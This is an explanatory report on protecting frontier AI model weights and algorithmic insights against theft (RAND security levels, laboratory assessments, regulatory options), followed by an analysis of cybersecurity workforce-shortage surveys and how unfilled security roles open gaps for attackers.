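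One of the main protections at the higher security levels is a limit on how fast data can leave the system, which works because model weights are so large. If the weights take up *S* bytes and the outside connection carries at most *b* bytes a second, copying them out takes at least *S*/*b* seconds. RAND puts the weights of leading models in the terabytes. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, stealing 2 terabytes of weights would take at least 231 days, which gives defenders a long time to notice.

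The same limit restricts legitimate use. If customers receive 20 gigabytes of answers a day, an average of about 230 kilobytes a second, the limit in the example would block more than half of them. A company could raise the limit and check that outgoing data looks like ordinary text, but an attacker who controlled the whole outgoing stream could then take the weights in 100 days. RAND notes that commercial models need to be available online, which makes them hard to isolate. A laboratory that only does research could set a much stricter limit.

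### Why RAND promises less at SL5

RAND says that systems at the lower security levels can "likely" stop the relevant attackers, but defines SL5 as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to do so. The definition of OC5 helps explain the difference. These attackers have expertise years ahead of what is publicly known, so a company cannot hire someone to test its defences against everything they can do. Even if the testers it hires fail to get in, OC5 attackers might still get in.

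A record without known thefts would not prove that a company meets SL5, because the best attackers are also the best at hiding. An SL5 claim therefore has to rest on an argument about the system's design. For instance, a company might argue that even an attacker who exploits an unknown flaw in the server software cannot send data through a cable faster than the cable's hardware allows. That is a strong argument that the design limits remote theft, but it does not cover someone who carries out a disk.

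SL4 does not provide complete protection either, since it covers only "most" standard operations. If a system stops 80 per cent of them and states make five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. The operation would also need to go unnoticed long enough to finish the copying.

### Protecting ideas, and the cost of the highest levels

Limiting connection speed does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights. At the limit of 100 kilobytes per second, a kilobyte of text describing a new training technique would get out in a hundredth of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define separate insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five operational capacities, and identify 44 attack vectors.

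Insight security builds on weight security, partly because someone who has the weights may be able to work out how the developer produced them. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly good practice that many leading developers may already follow. ISL3 adds formal rules for classifying documents, an insider-threat programme, separated networks and checks on suppliers. A company may choose SL4 for weights and ISL2 for insights, for example, if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

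At ISL4 and ISL5, the work moves into isolated, shielded sites where each team sees only its own part. Researchers there could not install a new open-source package in a minute, because someone would have to inspect whatever came in, and they could not paste an error message into an outside chatbot.

Vetting to government standards takes time and excludes people. A company that urgently needs a specialist may have to wait for an investigation to finish. Many AI researchers in the United States come from other countries, and some may have no realistic way to pass. Limits on travel and communication could also keep researchers away from conferences, where they recruit colleagues and learn about others' work.

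An AI company cannot grant its own security clearances or make an intelligence agency disclose which suppliers a foreign service has compromised. Gupta reports that Brianna Rosen, a former official at the White House National Security Council, wants AI companies to get classified threat assessments and specialised government expertise. Government help could come with conditions on whom a company hires or where it sells its models.

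Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers who may eventually need ISL4 or ISL5 to plan now for the parts that take longest, including buildings, vetting programmes and verified supply chains. They do not argue that every developer should accept these costs.

### Where the laboratories stand

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that Reuters could not verify this and did not immediately receive a response from either company. Rosen, who has studied both companies' security practices, put them slightly lower and told the Financial Times they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

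Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. Gupta's account omits this objection and includes only a statement that Anthropic has invested significantly in protecting its weights and that companies and governments need to keep cooperating. If the objection is accurate, the assessments could be wrong in either direction. An outsider can learn how a company hires people and what its policies require, but cannot easily tell whether an engineer's account could copy the weights, and so may miss a good defence or a serious gap.

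Faisal reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, said its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer met the necessary standard.

Excluding sophisticated insiders may also explain part of the rating. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including a senior researcher with wide access, so a company could meet a target that leaves out the most capable insiders and still miss SL3. News coverage concentrated on Chinese hackers, whom Anthropic had already said it could not reliably stop. The claim that the companies may not be fully protected against criminal gangs and their own employees is more surprising.

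The companies' policies are hard to compare because they describe their targets differently. Google DeepMind's 2025 policy recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists kinds of control, such as access management and layered defences, but does not promise a RAND level, so readers cannot tell from the list alone whether OpenAI intends to stop an OC4 operation.

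Other observers place the industry at about the same point. *Closing the AI Security Gap* rates leading companies as roughly equivalent to SL3. The Washington Times (2024) reported that researchers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, had met insiders at several leading laboratories and found the laboratories' defences against espionage very poor. These assessments come from people who want stronger security and may share some sources, but no company has published evidence that it has reached SL4.

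US officials' concern about encryption made the December report seem more urgent. Gupta says that the two companies had developed software able to break some encryption standards. Daily Sabah more cautiously describes unspecified discoveries that the NSA called a significant threat, and cites a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread. If the discoveries are mathematical methods, a thief might need only a few pages of notes to use them, and no model weights. A rating for weight security would then be weak evidence of how well the companies protect the discoveries.

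### What is publicly known about state theft

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading commercial model. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) says that Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting US laboratories and cites extensive evidence of attempts to steal intellectual property, including from companies that build leading models. These attempts make espionage against the laboratories plausible, but they do not show that anyone has taken a model.

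The known incidents involve people other than state operators. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Its examples are a Meta model that appeared online in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Also in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. OpenAI reportedly believed the hacker was a private individual. The public learned of the breach from the New York Times in July 2024, more than a year after it happened.

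In another case, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two of those weeks. Anthropic learned of it only through an outside tip in April 2026, then contained the access to Mythos within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Anthropic says nobody took weights or customer data.

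The lack of a confirmed state theft of a model is weak evidence that none has happened. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a skilled one deletes the records of the copying. A company that does discover a theft may keep quiet for fear of lawsuits and lost customers, and its government may classify the details to avoid revealing how it found out. The state that stole the model also has strong reasons to keep its use secret.

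A calculation shows how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and a 90 per cent chance that such a theft would have stayed secret until now. If no theft happened, there would be no confirmed case. After hearing of none, the person should put the probability of a theft at

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.18.

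The estimate falls from 20 per cent to about 18, or to about 11 for someone who believed that half of all such thefts would become public. Ding's uploads went unnoticed for 19 months, and the evidence in court did not establish that an intelligence service had helped him. This is a reason to doubt that the public would hear quickly about a better-planned theft.

### Whether companies should aim for SL5

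Arnold's main argument for military-grade security is that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months. A company that waits until it has a model that a state would spend a billion dollars to steal will have started building too late. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team also argues that companies are not yet ready for attention from states, but thinks the problem is solvable.

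Supporters of lighter regulation reply that AI companies already have strong reasons to protect their technology. In Arnold's summary of their case, the companies do not want a disaster or Chinese dominance of the field, and export controls on chips will slow China while US developers innovate. Heavy security could weaken this strategy by slowing those developers. Rosen, who wants stronger protection, also accepts that isolating systems and limiting employees' access could slow model development.

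Companies may still spend too little on security, because other people would bear part of the harm from a theft. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion and lowers the probability of a theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the measure saves it $500 million on average, so it has no financial reason to pay for it. If the theft would also cost the public $50 billion, the average total saving is $5.5 billion, well above the measure's cost. These figures are invented, and the dispute is largely about whether the public's loss would be anywhere near that large.

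The case for SL5 also depends on how long the stolen model stays valuable. If competitors will publish something equally good in six months, the thief gains only six months, and a security programme that delays the developer by a year loses more time than it protects. The case is much stronger if the model can help build better models, because the thief's advantage may then grow. It is weakest if the developer plans to release the weights anyway. RAND excludes such models from its framework, since there is no point securing weights that anyone will be able to download.

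Secrecy could also make it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed requiring laboratories to disclose their safety tests and plans for reducing risks. Arnold, who has written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy, supports disclosure but considers it insufficient against theft. Outside scrutiny and security conflict most when outsiders need access to the systems. Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wants independent evaluators to have such access. Each evaluator would be another person a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit. Vetting evaluators and having them work on the company's own isolated machines would reduce that risk but make them somewhat less independent.

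It seems easier to justify starting the slowest preparations now than demanding SL5 from every developer. A company still below SL3 has cheaper gaps to close, and working through 262 controls will take its security staff months. But if it designs its next data centre without room for an isolated network, it may have to rebuild later.

### What other industries' rules suggest

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, examined seven US systems for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that created these systems believed market forces alone would not produce adequate protection. The study found that such systems need capable leadership, clear requirements, and ways to check and enforce compliance. When any of these is weak, more companies leave gaps in their security.

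An AI rule could fail in the same way. If a law required SL4 but the regulator had no inspectors who understood AI data centres, companies could report compliance and nobody would know whether it was true. If inspectors found a serious gap but could only write a letter, a company in a close race might ignore it. Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching the burden to each company's risk and capacity, so that a start-up with a harmless model does not need the same protection as a developer whose model could help design weapons.

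They compare four approaches for AI and rate each one.

| Approach | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | How well it limits the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces on all high-risk developers | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
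| Self-regulation with voluntary government help | Low | Low | High |

Mandatory standards are the only approach they consider strong enough to aim at stopping state attackers. Congress would have to pass a law, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect companies in person, run its own test attacks and protect whistleblowers. The institute could fine a developer or suspend its operations. Under the federal-use scheme, a company that found the rules too strict could give up its government contracts, and under industry certification it could decline to join.

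These ratings are informed judgements, because nobody has tried the approaches on AI developers. The comparison with older industries is also limited, because a nuclear plant may use the same reactor for decades, while an AI company changes its software every day. An annual inspection would be out of date within a week. Continuous monitoring would fit better, but the regulator would then hold detailed information about the companies' defences and become a target itself.

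Voluntary cooperation could still give companies help that they cannot easily buy. Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government open its test attacks and personnel vetting to AI developers and share more intelligence with them. A developer could use that help to work towards SL4 before any law required it. Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA, doubts that voluntary action is enough. She told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

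## How the shortage of defenders is measured

A law requiring stronger security would help only if AI developers could find people to do the work. The best-known evidence that they might struggle is *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024), by ISC2, a non-profit association that certifies security professionals. It estimated that 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity worldwide and that organisations needed another 4.8 million. Both figures cover all security work, not just the protection of AI systems.

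### How ISC2 arrived at 4.8 million

No global body counts security staff, so ISC2 starts with the United States, where it combines three kinds of estimate. First, it multiplies the number of security staff that survey respondents report by the number of US businesses of each size. Second, it adjusts outside figures, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of cybersecurity analysts, to fit its own definition. Third, it projects earlier years' results forward. ISC2 then uses the US result as the baseline for other countries, most of which have no reliable outside estimate.

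Small errors in the survey answers become large errors in the estimated gap when they are multiplied by the number of businesses. Suppose a country has 200,000 small firms, and respondents' answers suggest that each wants an average of half an extra security worker. That adds 100,000 people to the gap. If the true average is a fifth of a worker, the correct figure is 40,000. Small firms are also the hardest to survey, because ISC2 questions people responsible for security and many small firms have nobody in that role. Only about 2 per cent of the 2024 respondents worked at firms with two to nine people, although most businesses are that small.

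ISC2 calculates the gap as

gap = (*D* − *W*) − (*E* − *L*),

where *D* is the number of security staff that organisations would like to employ over the next year, *W* is the number they employ now, *E* is the number of people about to enter the field and *L* the number about to leave. If a small country's organisations employ 8,000 people and would like 12,000, while 1,500 are about to enter and 500 to leave, the gap is 4,000 − 1,000 = 3,000.

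The result depends heavily on *D*, which ISC2 also describes as the number of people that respondents say their organisations need to secure themselves properly. ISC2 adds that hiring freezes and layoffs do not affect the gap, because the need stays the same whether or not an organisation can pay. If a hospital employs eight security staff and its security manager says it needs twelve, the missing four count towards the gap even if the hospital has no open posts.

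ISC2 warns that the gap is not an estimate of job openings, but others treat it as one. *Cybersecurity hiring trends to watch*, by the training company QuickStart, calls the 4.8 million "unfilled global positions". Deccan Chronicle's *Cyber Talent Gap Widens as Hybrid Skill Demand Outpaces Supply* (2026) reports a claim by the consultancy Accenture that 46 per cent of cybersecurity positions are vacant. ISC2's gap is 46.6 per cent of the total when added to its workforce estimate. The similarity may be a coincidence, but the 46 per cent may also be ISC2's gap, which counts people whom managers would like to have, misreported as vacancies.

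ISC2's workforce estimate and its gap cover different countries, so their sum does not measure how many workers the world needs. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* uses the sum, 10.2 million, that way, which would mean the world has just over half the workers it needs. ISC2 left China and India out of the workforce estimate, for lack of reliable data, but included them in the gap. The formula also requires a current workforce for every country, and ISC2's appendix does not explain what it used for those two.

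The gap grew by 19.1 per cent, or roughly 760,000 people, from 2023 to 2024, while the estimated workforce grew by 0.1 per cent. Most of the increase probably came from respondents wanting more colleagues, in a year when 37 per cent of them reported budget cuts and 25 per cent reported layoffs.

### Why ISC2 stopped publishing the gap

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) does not estimate the workforce gap. ISC2 explains that respondents in 2024 and 2025 considered critical skills a greater need than additional people.

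This is a good reason to measure skills, but a weaker reason to stop measuring headcount. In 2024, 64 per cent of respondents already thought that skills gaps could do more harm than a staff shortage, and ISC2 still published its estimate of the workforce gap. The series also ended just as staffing seemed to improve. In 2025, 34 per cent said they had the right number of staff, up from 30 per cent, and 4 per cent said they had too many. The share with a shortage therefore fell from 67 per cent to about 62 per cent. Without the estimate, outsiders cannot tell whether the gap would also have shrunk.

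Some of the improvement may come from a change in who answered, since the share of respondents in the United States fell from 46 to 34 per cent. ISC2 published its 2025 study in December and had apparently not published a 2026 study by late October 2026.

### What the surveys ask

ISC2 (2025) announced that 88 per cent of respondents had experienced "at least one significant cybersecurity consequence" in their organisations because of a skills shortage. These consequences include misconfigured systems (reported by 24 per cent), putting underqualified people into roles (25 per cent), and having no time or resources for training (25 per cent). The 88 per cent is therefore not a count of attacks, since it could include someone whose team was too busy to train but was never attacked. It also counts people rather than organisations, and several respondents may work for the same large company.

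SANS, which trains security professionals, runs a rival survey with its certification arm, GIAC. SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports that 60 per cent of organisations chose "not having the right staff" as their bigger problem and 40 per cent chose "not enough staff". The difference was four percentage points a year earlier.

Respondents have to choose between skills and staff numbers, even if their organisation lacks both or neither. SANS also states in *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) that its percentages generally leave out respondents who were unsure. If 54 of 100 respondents chose skills, 36 chose staff numbers and 10 were unsure, SANS would report 60 per cent for skills rather than 54 per cent.

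The two problems also cause each other. Rob T. Lee, head of research at SANS, says organisations have people, but those people are too busy with daily operations to develop new skills. In the survey, 60 per cent named lack of time due to workload as their greatest barrier to training. Hiring another analyst to handle routine alerts could give the rest of the team time to learn, and so might close what the survey classifies as a skills gap.

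Survey answers also depend on who gives them. In a survey by ISC2 (2026), 94 per cent of managers involved in security training said their training was keeping up with new technology or was ahead of it. In the 2025 study, which questioned security staff more broadly, 95 per cent said their team lacked at least one skill. Both can be true, since up-to-date training can still leave gaps, but the managers were assessing programmes they help to run.

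Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) includes another survey, this one of security team leaders. The table compares the main surveys.

| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISC2, 2024 | 15,852 security professionals | Whether the team is short of staff | 67% said yes |
| ISC2, 2025 | 16,029 security professionals | How serious the team's skills needs are | 59% said critical or significant |
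| ISC2, December 2025 | 995 managers in six countries | Whether training keeps up with technology | 94% said it keeps up or is ahead |
| SANS and GIAC, 2026 | 947 security leaders and recruitment staff | Whether skills or staff numbers are the bigger problem | 60% chose skills |
| Cisco, May 2026 | 8,000 security leaders in 30 markets | What is hardest to find in entry-level candidates | 49% named experience with AI agents |

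A larger sample reduces random error but does not fix a vague question or an unrepresentative group of respondents. If SANS had chosen its 947 respondents at random, its 60 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about three points. The wording of the question and the missing "unsure" answers could shift the figure by more than that.

The surveys give different figures even for breaches, which should be easier to count than skills. SANS reports that 27 per cent of organisations had breaches caused directly by gaps in their staff's capabilities. In ISC2's 2024 survey, 17 per cent of those willing to answer reported a material breach of any kind in the previous year. Respondents to the two surveys may have meant different things by a breach, or had different periods in mind.

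### What vacancies add

Job advertisements avoid some of these problems because an employer has to place one, not just give an opinion. The staffing firm CyberSN counts US cybersecurity job advertisements from January to September each year, after removing duplicates.

| January to September | US cybersecurity advertisements | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 | – |
| 2024 | 244,911 | −10.5% |
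| 2025 | 320,210 | +30.7% |
| 2026 | 235,786 | −26.4% |

The 2026 total is the lowest of the four years, but *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026) points out that 2025 was unusually high. The fall from 2024 is about 4 per cent. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5 per cent of one another, so demand may have settled at a lower level.

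US advertisements for security jobs fell by a tenth from 2023 to 2024, while ISC2's estimate of the shortage rose by almost a fifth. Security Management also cites LinkedIn data showing declines in new security advertisements in the United States, Singapore and France. ISC2's respondents wanted more colleagues while employers were advertising fewer jobs. Smaller hiring budgets would explain this better than a simple lack of candidates, which would normally leave more posts open.

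Cybersecurity job advertisements in the G7, a group of seven large economies that includes the United States, were 9.5 per cent higher from October 2025 to March 2026 than a year earlier. Cisco published this figure for the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of eleven companies. By contrast, CyberSN's monthly US figures for January to March 2026 were all below those of 2025. Growth in other G7 countries or in late 2025 could explain the difference, and so could the use of different job sites.

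Job advertisements measure demand rather than shortage, because a hundred jobs filled within a week and a hundred left open for a year produce the same count. A drop in advertisements is also hard to interpret. CyberSN's chief executive, Deidre Diamond, attributes the swings in advertisements for security leaders mainly to turnover among other executives, which can put hiring on hold without changing how many security leaders a company needs.

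The consortium's figures also offer limited evidence of a sharp turn towards experienced staff. Advertisements with senior titles grew by 65 per cent in a year, and those with junior titles by 5.9 per cent. However, Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year* (2026) notes that senior titles made up only 6.7 per cent of all advertisements and junior titles 0.7 per cent, so more than nine in ten had neither. Cisco used titles because many advertisements do not state the years of experience required. It acknowledges that a title is partly a marketing choice, and a company may call a job "senior" to make it more attractive.

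### How many people can secure AI systems

"AI skills" can mean using AI tools or protecting AI systems. An analyst who asks a chatbot to summarise a week of alerts is using an AI tool. Someone who tests whether a company's email agent obeys planted instructions is helping to protect an AI system, which is the skill AI developers need most.

Cisco reports that the share of G7 cybersecurity job advertisements requiring AI skills rose from 14.2 to 28.5 per cent in a year. The total number of cybersecurity advertisements also grew, so the number requiring AI skills rose to about 2.2 times its earlier level. The recruitment site Indeed identified these advertisements by searching for keywords, which do not reliably distinguish a job defending models from one that involves using an AI coding assistant. Among security advertisements that mentioned AI agents, 55 per cent asked for Python automation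 skills, 42 per cent for skills in securing models, and 27 per cent for experience of attacking AI systems to test them.

The doubling may not hold for the United States. CyberSN found that the share of US advertisements mentioning AI or machine learning fell from 15.1 per cent in 2025 to 14.6 per cent in 2026. More advertisements should mention AI skills than require them, yet CyberSN's share is about half of Cisco's. The two probably searched for different words, and employers' real demand for AI skills could be closer to either figure.

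Counting job titles gives a narrower measure. US advertisements for AI security engineers more than tripled from 2025 to 2026, but they numbered only about 2,400, or 1 per cent of the total. Lee found more than 2,500 advertisements for AI and machine-learning security engineers open on a single day in March 2026, though his count may include other countries, or the same job on several sites. Growth rates can be especially misleading for new specialities. Cisco reports that advertisements for digital forensics analysts, who reconstruct what happened after an incident, grew by 453 per cent, but it found only 197 forensics advertisements requiring AI skills in a year.

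The people who could fill these jobs are even harder to count. In ISC2's 2025 study, 35 per cent of respondents were learning about weaknesses in AI systems and 17 per cent had an AI qualification, but neither figure measures how many could stop an attack. SANS found that 34 per cent of organisations adding roles had filled posts for AI security specialists, so candidates exist, but employers may have hired people who were still learning.

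Employers don't yet agree on what the job involves. In *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026), ISC2's chief executive, Scott Beale, says that banks and hospitals still describe such roles very differently, and that future demand for security staff and the most important AI skills remain uncertain. ISC2's new coalition of employers and other organisations hopes to have its first guides to hiring and writing job descriptions by spring 2027. Until employers use similar definitions, two surveys could count different people under the same job title.

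Inexperience may also distort what security staff report. In the 2025 study, 11 per cent of respondents said they had encountered data poisoning in the past year. Poisoning is hard to detect, and 41 per cent of respondents named AI as a skill their team needed. Some respondents may have reported ordinary bad data as poisoning or missed real attacks.

There is little direct evidence on how AI laboratories and public institutes compete for these specialists. ISC2's list of industries has no category for AI developers, so its figures cannot show whether the laboratories are hiring people whom government agencies also want. Advertised salaries provide some indirect evidence. In US data cited by Cisco, the median advertised salary for security jobs requiring AI skills was 14.9 per cent above the median for all security jobs. A public institute with fixed pay scales would find that difficult to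 match, and 41 per cent of ISC2's respondents in government reported cuts to their security budgets in 2025. However, the premium may partly reflect seniority, and it does not show what the leading laboratories pay.

### Whether the shortage is real

Some critics think the industry has mistaken a lack of money for a lack of people, and ISC2's own surveys partly support them. In 2023 respondents said the main reason for shortages was that qualified people were hard to find, but in 2024 they said it was lack of budget. In 2025, 33 per cent said their organisations could not afford enough staff. When asked why their teams lacked skills, 30 per cent said they could not find suitable people and 29 per cent said they lacked the budget to hire enough, so both problems seem real.

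Employers' spending plans also fit the criticism. When Cisco asked security leaders to choose up to three areas for investment over the next two years, 36 per cent chose AI-powered defence, the most common answer, and 25 per cent chose people. Jeff Combs, a recruitment consultant, told Infosecurity Magazine's *Hiring for the AI Era* that he had seen a "staggering" number of security professionals laid off in three years because of AI, some of them by companies cutting payroll to pay for it. Ajay Hayre of the recruitment firm Robert Walters has not seen vacancies fall, but he has seen a shift towards jobs requiring AI expertise. Both see only part of the market, and Combs may hear mostly from people who have lost their jobs.

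ISC2 answers the budget argument by saying that its gap measured need, and that an organisation without money to hire is still exposed. That is fair, but the remedy is different, because training another thousand people will not help a hospital that cannot afford to employ them. Security managers also have good reasons to say they need more staff, much as a head teacher might say a school needs more teachers.

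Pay is another test of whether defenders are scarce. If employers everywhere were competing for millions of missing workers, most security staff could expect large pay rises. In the 2025 study, 57 per cent of respondents had received a rise of 1 to 9 per cent over the past year and 20 per cent had received none. Tight budgets could hold pay down even in a shortage, so these figures are only moderate evidence against a general shortage. They do not rule out severe shortages in a few specialisms.

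Employers' demand for experience may create part of the shortage. SANS reports that 27 per cent of organisations found roles requiring at least 15 years' experience the hardest to fill, while only 4 per cent named entry-level roles. Cisco describes employers asking for senior-level skills in jobs they advertise as entry-level. According to Security Management, more than 30 per cent of respondents to ISC2's 2024 survey had no entry-level colleagues on their teams. Companies that hire only experienced people rely on other companies to train them, and the supply shrinks if they all do this. AI tools may worsen the problem. In ISC2's (2026) survey of security professionals who use AI, 56 per cent said it had reduced the need for entry-level roles, although 53 per cent thought it was creating new ones.

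The publishers also have something to sell. ISC2 and GIAC sell certifications, SANS sells courses, and ISC2 is preparing a certificate in AI security. Members of the AI Workforce Consortium sell AI products and have promised to train millions of people to use AI. SANS announced that certifications had overtaken academic degrees as a hiring signal, but the claim rests on answers to two different questions. Certifications ranked first among ways to check someone's skills, at 64 per cent, while degrees ranked last among hiring priorities, at 17 per cent.

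These interests do not fully explain what the publishers say. A headcount shortage encourages newcomers to buy a first certificate, and a skills gap encourages experienced staff to buy another, so ISC2 had no obvious commercial reason to switch from one message to the other. Lee publicly attacked the claim that millions of jobs are unfilled, although that claim had probably brought students to SANS. Beale says ISC2's planned certificate is only part of the answer. The publishers also disclose much of what a critic needs. ISC2 gives its formula, and Cisco warns that the job advertisements it uses cover only the G7 and lag behind changes in AI.

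### Which figures can bear weight

ISC2's figure of 4.8 million is a rough estimate of how many more colleagues security staff wanted in 2024, and whether that number has since risen or fallen is unknown. The figure is not a sound basis for deciding how many people to train or estimating how many vacancies exist.

ISC2 and SANS both found that teams lack particular skills, and this finding is stronger because they used different questions and different respondents. AI and cloud security were the two most common needs in ISC2's 2024 and 2025 studies. The percentages are less reliable than the ranking, since a bank and a small charity may interpret "significant" differently.

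CyberSN's totals are useful for tracking advertised jobs in the United States, but a fall in them would not prove that the shortage has ended. They also support the conclusion that AI security engineering is a small speciality that grew quickly in 2026. The doubling of demand for AI skills across the G7 is less certain, and neither source can show how many qualified people are available.

A better measure would count jobs that an employer has approved and funded, at normal pay, but still cannot fill after six months. The closest figure comes from SANS, which found that 55 per cent of senior hires take six months or longer, but this includes delays caused by slow interviews and unrealistic requirements as well as a lack of candidates. An AI developer can get a more precise measure from its own records by checking how many qualified people applied for each open post, how many turned down the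 salary, and which security tests nobody on the current team knows how to run.

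## How missing skills become openings for attackers

When a security job stays unfilled, its work either passes to colleagues who are already busy or stops. It may be months before anything goes wrong, because an attacker still has to find any weakness this leaves. How much skill that takes depends on which task was neglected.

### From an empty post to a break-in

Suppose a company's only cloud security engineer resigns in March and nobody replaces her. In April a product team rents a server to try out a chatbot on customer records. The engineer kept the list of the company's systems, so nobody adds the new server to it. The team turns off the login page during testing and forgets to turn it back on. In May a vendor publishes a fix for a serious flaw in one of the server's programs, but nobody installs it. In June the cloud provider sends an alert about a connection from abroad, but several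 hundred other alerts are still unread. By the time an analyst opens the new one, the intruder has copied the records and started attacking other systems, and nobody left at the company is sure how to shut the intruder out.

The table gives the weakest attacker who could use each opening, on RAND's scale. The grades are a judgement.

| Opening | Work that lapsed | Lowest grade that benefits |
|---|---|---|
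| Unknown server | Keeping a list of systems | OC1, if a public search engine lists the server |
| Missing login page | Checking settings | OC1 |
| Late patch | Installing fixes | OC1 once somebody publishes a ready-made attack, OC2 or OC3 before that |
| Unread alert | Sorting and investigating alerts | OC2, since the intruder needs to know what to do with the extra time |
| Slow response | Practising how to remove an intruder | OC3, for example a gang that needs days to find and destroy the backups |

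More capable attackers can use all of these openings too, but they depend on them less.

Unknown systems are common in AI because employees adopt tools without asking, a practice known as shadow AI. A summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, puts shadow AI incidents at 43 per cent, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Even a fully staffed team can have blind spots. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report*, which draws on the security firm's investigations, warns that the usual monitoring software does not run on many devices at the edge of a network or on the systems that host virtual machines.

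### How a backlog of alerts grows

Suppose a team receives 180 alerts a day and each of its five analysts can clear 40. Together they can clear 200, so they keep up. If one analyst leaves, the other four can clear only 160, and the backlog grows by 20 alerts a day.

If the remaining analysts read 160 alerts a day in order of arrival and the backlog grows by 20 a day, an alert that arrives on day *t* of the vacancy waits about 20*t*/160, or *t*/8, days. After six months, or 130 working days, the backlog is 2,600 alerts and a new one waits more than 16 working days. Once a replacement starts, the team can read only 20 more alerts a day than arrive, so clearing the backlog takes another 130 working days, and a six-month vacancy slows the team for a year.

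Real teams look at the most alarming alerts first instead of going strictly in order, work faster under pressure, and turn off rules that produce too many false alarms. These habits keep the backlog down, but the team may miss an important alert. The model also leaves out busy days, when even five analysts could fall behind, and the chance that overwork drives a second analyst to resign. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes the same problem in programmes that pay outsiders to report software flaws. Reports arrived faster than people could check them, and the backlog forced some programmes to close, including one at cURL, a widely used open-source tool.

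Mandiant's cases suggest how much a delay can matter. In 9 per cent of its 2025 investigations, one group broke in and handed its access to another, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The median time between break-in and hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

No analyst can respond in 22 seconds, but defenders often have more time than that, because the first group installs the second group's tools straight away and the second group uses them when it is ready. In one investigation, the second group became active about 70 minutes after a fake browser update infected a computer. It later destroyed backups and encrypted the victim's servers for ransom. An analyst who read the first alert within half an hour could have isolated that one computer before the second group became active. At the invented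 company, six months after the resignation, the alert would still have been unread two weeks later.

The first alert in such an attack also looks minor, because fake updates usually deliver ordinary malware. Mandiant advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. That is good advice, but a team that is already behind would have to leave other alerts unread to follow it.

### How missing barriers add up

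Most attacks have to get past several defences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four independent defences each stop an attack half the time. The attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. If two of the defences stop working because nobody maintains them, the probability rises to 0.5², or 25 per cent.

Repeated attempts increase the risk. Ten independent attacks have a 48 per cent chance of at least one success against four barriers and 94 per cent against two. This greatly benefits an opportunist who tries thousands of companies, because it doesn't matter which one has let its defences lapse.

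The model's weakest assumption is that the barriers fail independently. One overworked engineer may look after all four, or an attacker may be able to switch them all off with one stolen administrator's password. If the barriers always fail together, four are no better than one and the attack succeeds half the time. The model also assumes that every attacker has the same chance at every barrier and that nobody learns from a failed attempt. An unmaintained barrier may also keep working for a while, since a firewall with year-old rules still stops many older attacks.

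### How fast attackers exploit flaws, and how fast defenders fix them

Verizon, a US telecoms company, studied more than 22,000 data breaches from the year to October 2025 for the 2026 edition of its annual report. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31 per cent of the cases where the way in was known, up from 20 per cent, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

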